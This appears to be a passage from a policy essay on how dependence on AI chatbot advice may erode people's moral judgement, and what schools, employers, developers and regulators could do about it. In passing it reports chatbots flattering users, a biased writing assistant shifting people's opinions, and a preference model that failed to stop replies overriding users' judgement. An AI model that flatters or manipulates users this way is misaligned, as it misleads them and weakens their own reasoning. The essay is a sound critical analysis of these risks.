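Schools can guarantee pupils some practice in moral skills without AI. Pupils could argue in class about whether a character in a novel was right to lie, or work out with someone they have hurt how to put it right. A chatbot could help them prepare, but they would have to listen and answer in person. The theory of moral skill supports such lessons because they give pupils practice and a teacher who can correct them. There is hardly any research on AI and children's thinking, but if a city introduced the lessons at different times in schools chosen at random, researchers could compare pupils who had had them with pupils who had not. The lessons would still cover only part of a child's week, and a complete ban on AI at school would take a patient coach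 away from children who have no good one at home.

Employers could do something similar. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a survey of more than 300 office workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people said they thought critically about AI output mainly because they feared bad consequences in important work. If people think harder when they have to answer for the result, a company could let managers consult a chatbot about a dismissal but require them to explain it to the employee in their own words. This would also give the employee a person to hold responsible.

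Public information is the weakest of these remedies when used alone. Chalkidis and Søgaard want campaigns to counter the hype about AI, which they think leaves people unaware of the dangers. But when researchers warned people about a biased writing assistant, the warning did not reduce the assistant's effect on their opinions. Information may help more with decisions people make in advance, such as when to let a child use a chatbot. It also has to be accurate. Telling parents that AI rots the brain would go well beyond the evidence, and parents who later found that out might ignore a more careful warning.

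### What developers promise

Chalkidis and Søgaard's search did not cover the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave, and two of these deal with dependence directly. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to flatter users and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. The test is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse relying on Claude in that way. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to program. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it but should also help the person find support elsewhere. Anthropic also wants Claude to help society as a whole by helping people reason well by their own standards, and it counts complacency and unhealthy dependence among the ways AI could fail at this.

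OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models, also tells them not to be sycophantic. Since late 2025 it has included a section on users' ties to other people, under which models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on themselves. That section applies more directly to the divorced man than to the woman with the pension problem, who isn't lonely and feels nothing for her chatbot.

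These are real commitments, and Anthropic's comes close to the worry about moral life. But a document describes what a company intends, and training may not achieve it. When Anthropic's researchers tested one of the company's preference models, it did little to stop replies that took over the user's judgement. The companies can also rewrite the documents at any time. Reflective endorsement is also an imperfect test, because long reliance may change what a person endorses. Theodore would presumably say he is glad to have his adviser. He might be right about its investment advice, but he has had little practice at reflecting on anything else it tells him.

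### What the law requires

China's interim measures on human-like AI services go furthest. They took effect in July 2026 and apply to AI that imitates a person and forms a relationship with the user. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that the measures include assessments of mental risk, limits on time spent and reminders that the user is talking to a machine, but they found the exact scope unclear. The rules seem to have had some effect before they came into force, since the South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable custom humanlike agents.

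Chalkidis and Søgaard consider China the only country to have dealt directly with addiction to AI, though some American states have begun to address it. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. This law is separate from the one on catastrophic risk.

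The EU AI Act bans certain subliminal and manipulative techniques. Chalkidis and Søgaard think addiction falls outside this ban because companies don't intend it. That reading may be too narrow, since the ban also covers techniques that distort people's behaviour even if that isn't the aim, but only if they are likely to cause significant harm. The voluntary EU Code of Practice might cover some wider losses, though it applies to model providers. One of the Delphi experts pointed out that companies building products on someone else's model can ignore even safeguards that work.

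These rules mostly address companionship, manipulation and time spent. None would require checking whether people who get sensible advice every day can still judge for themselves. Legislators could hardly write such a requirement yet, because there is no accepted test.

### Who decides what to protect

The most familiar objection to these remedies is that they are paternalistic. The woman is an adult, and if she wants a straight answer about her brother, a company is presumptuous to decide that she needs practice. This objection is strong against hard limits but weaker against defaults she can change. A chatbot could ask once whether she wants a verdict or help reaching her own, and then respect her choice. The objection mostly fails for children, since adults already decide a great deal about how children learn.

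Companies also have commercial reasons to do little. Someone who learns to handle her own quarrels will ask a chatbot fewer questions, and people in one experiment said they were more likely to return to a chatbot that flattered them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Saeri and colleagues describe a similar problem for safety in general, in which a developer that holds back puts itself at a disadvantage while everyone shares the benefit. A legal standard that applied to all developers would remove some of that disadvantage. The Delphi experts mostly assigned responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, and much less to the public.

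The hardest objection is that anyone who protects people's values has to choose which values, or at least which abilities, to protect. If a developer keeps the woman's chatbot loyal to the values she had at 25, it may stop her from changing them. If the developer trains the chatbot to encourage reflection, it favours people who think all values should be open to question over those who think some should not. Governments face the same choice. China now limits dependence on human-like AI, and since 2023 it has also required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

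Protecting people's ability to reconsider, whatever they then conclude, is probably the least partisan option, but it isn't neutral, because a developer has to decide when the chatbot should stop and ask a question. If it questions the woman about reporting her brother but gives her a pork recipe without comment, the developer has decided which of her choices are moral ones.
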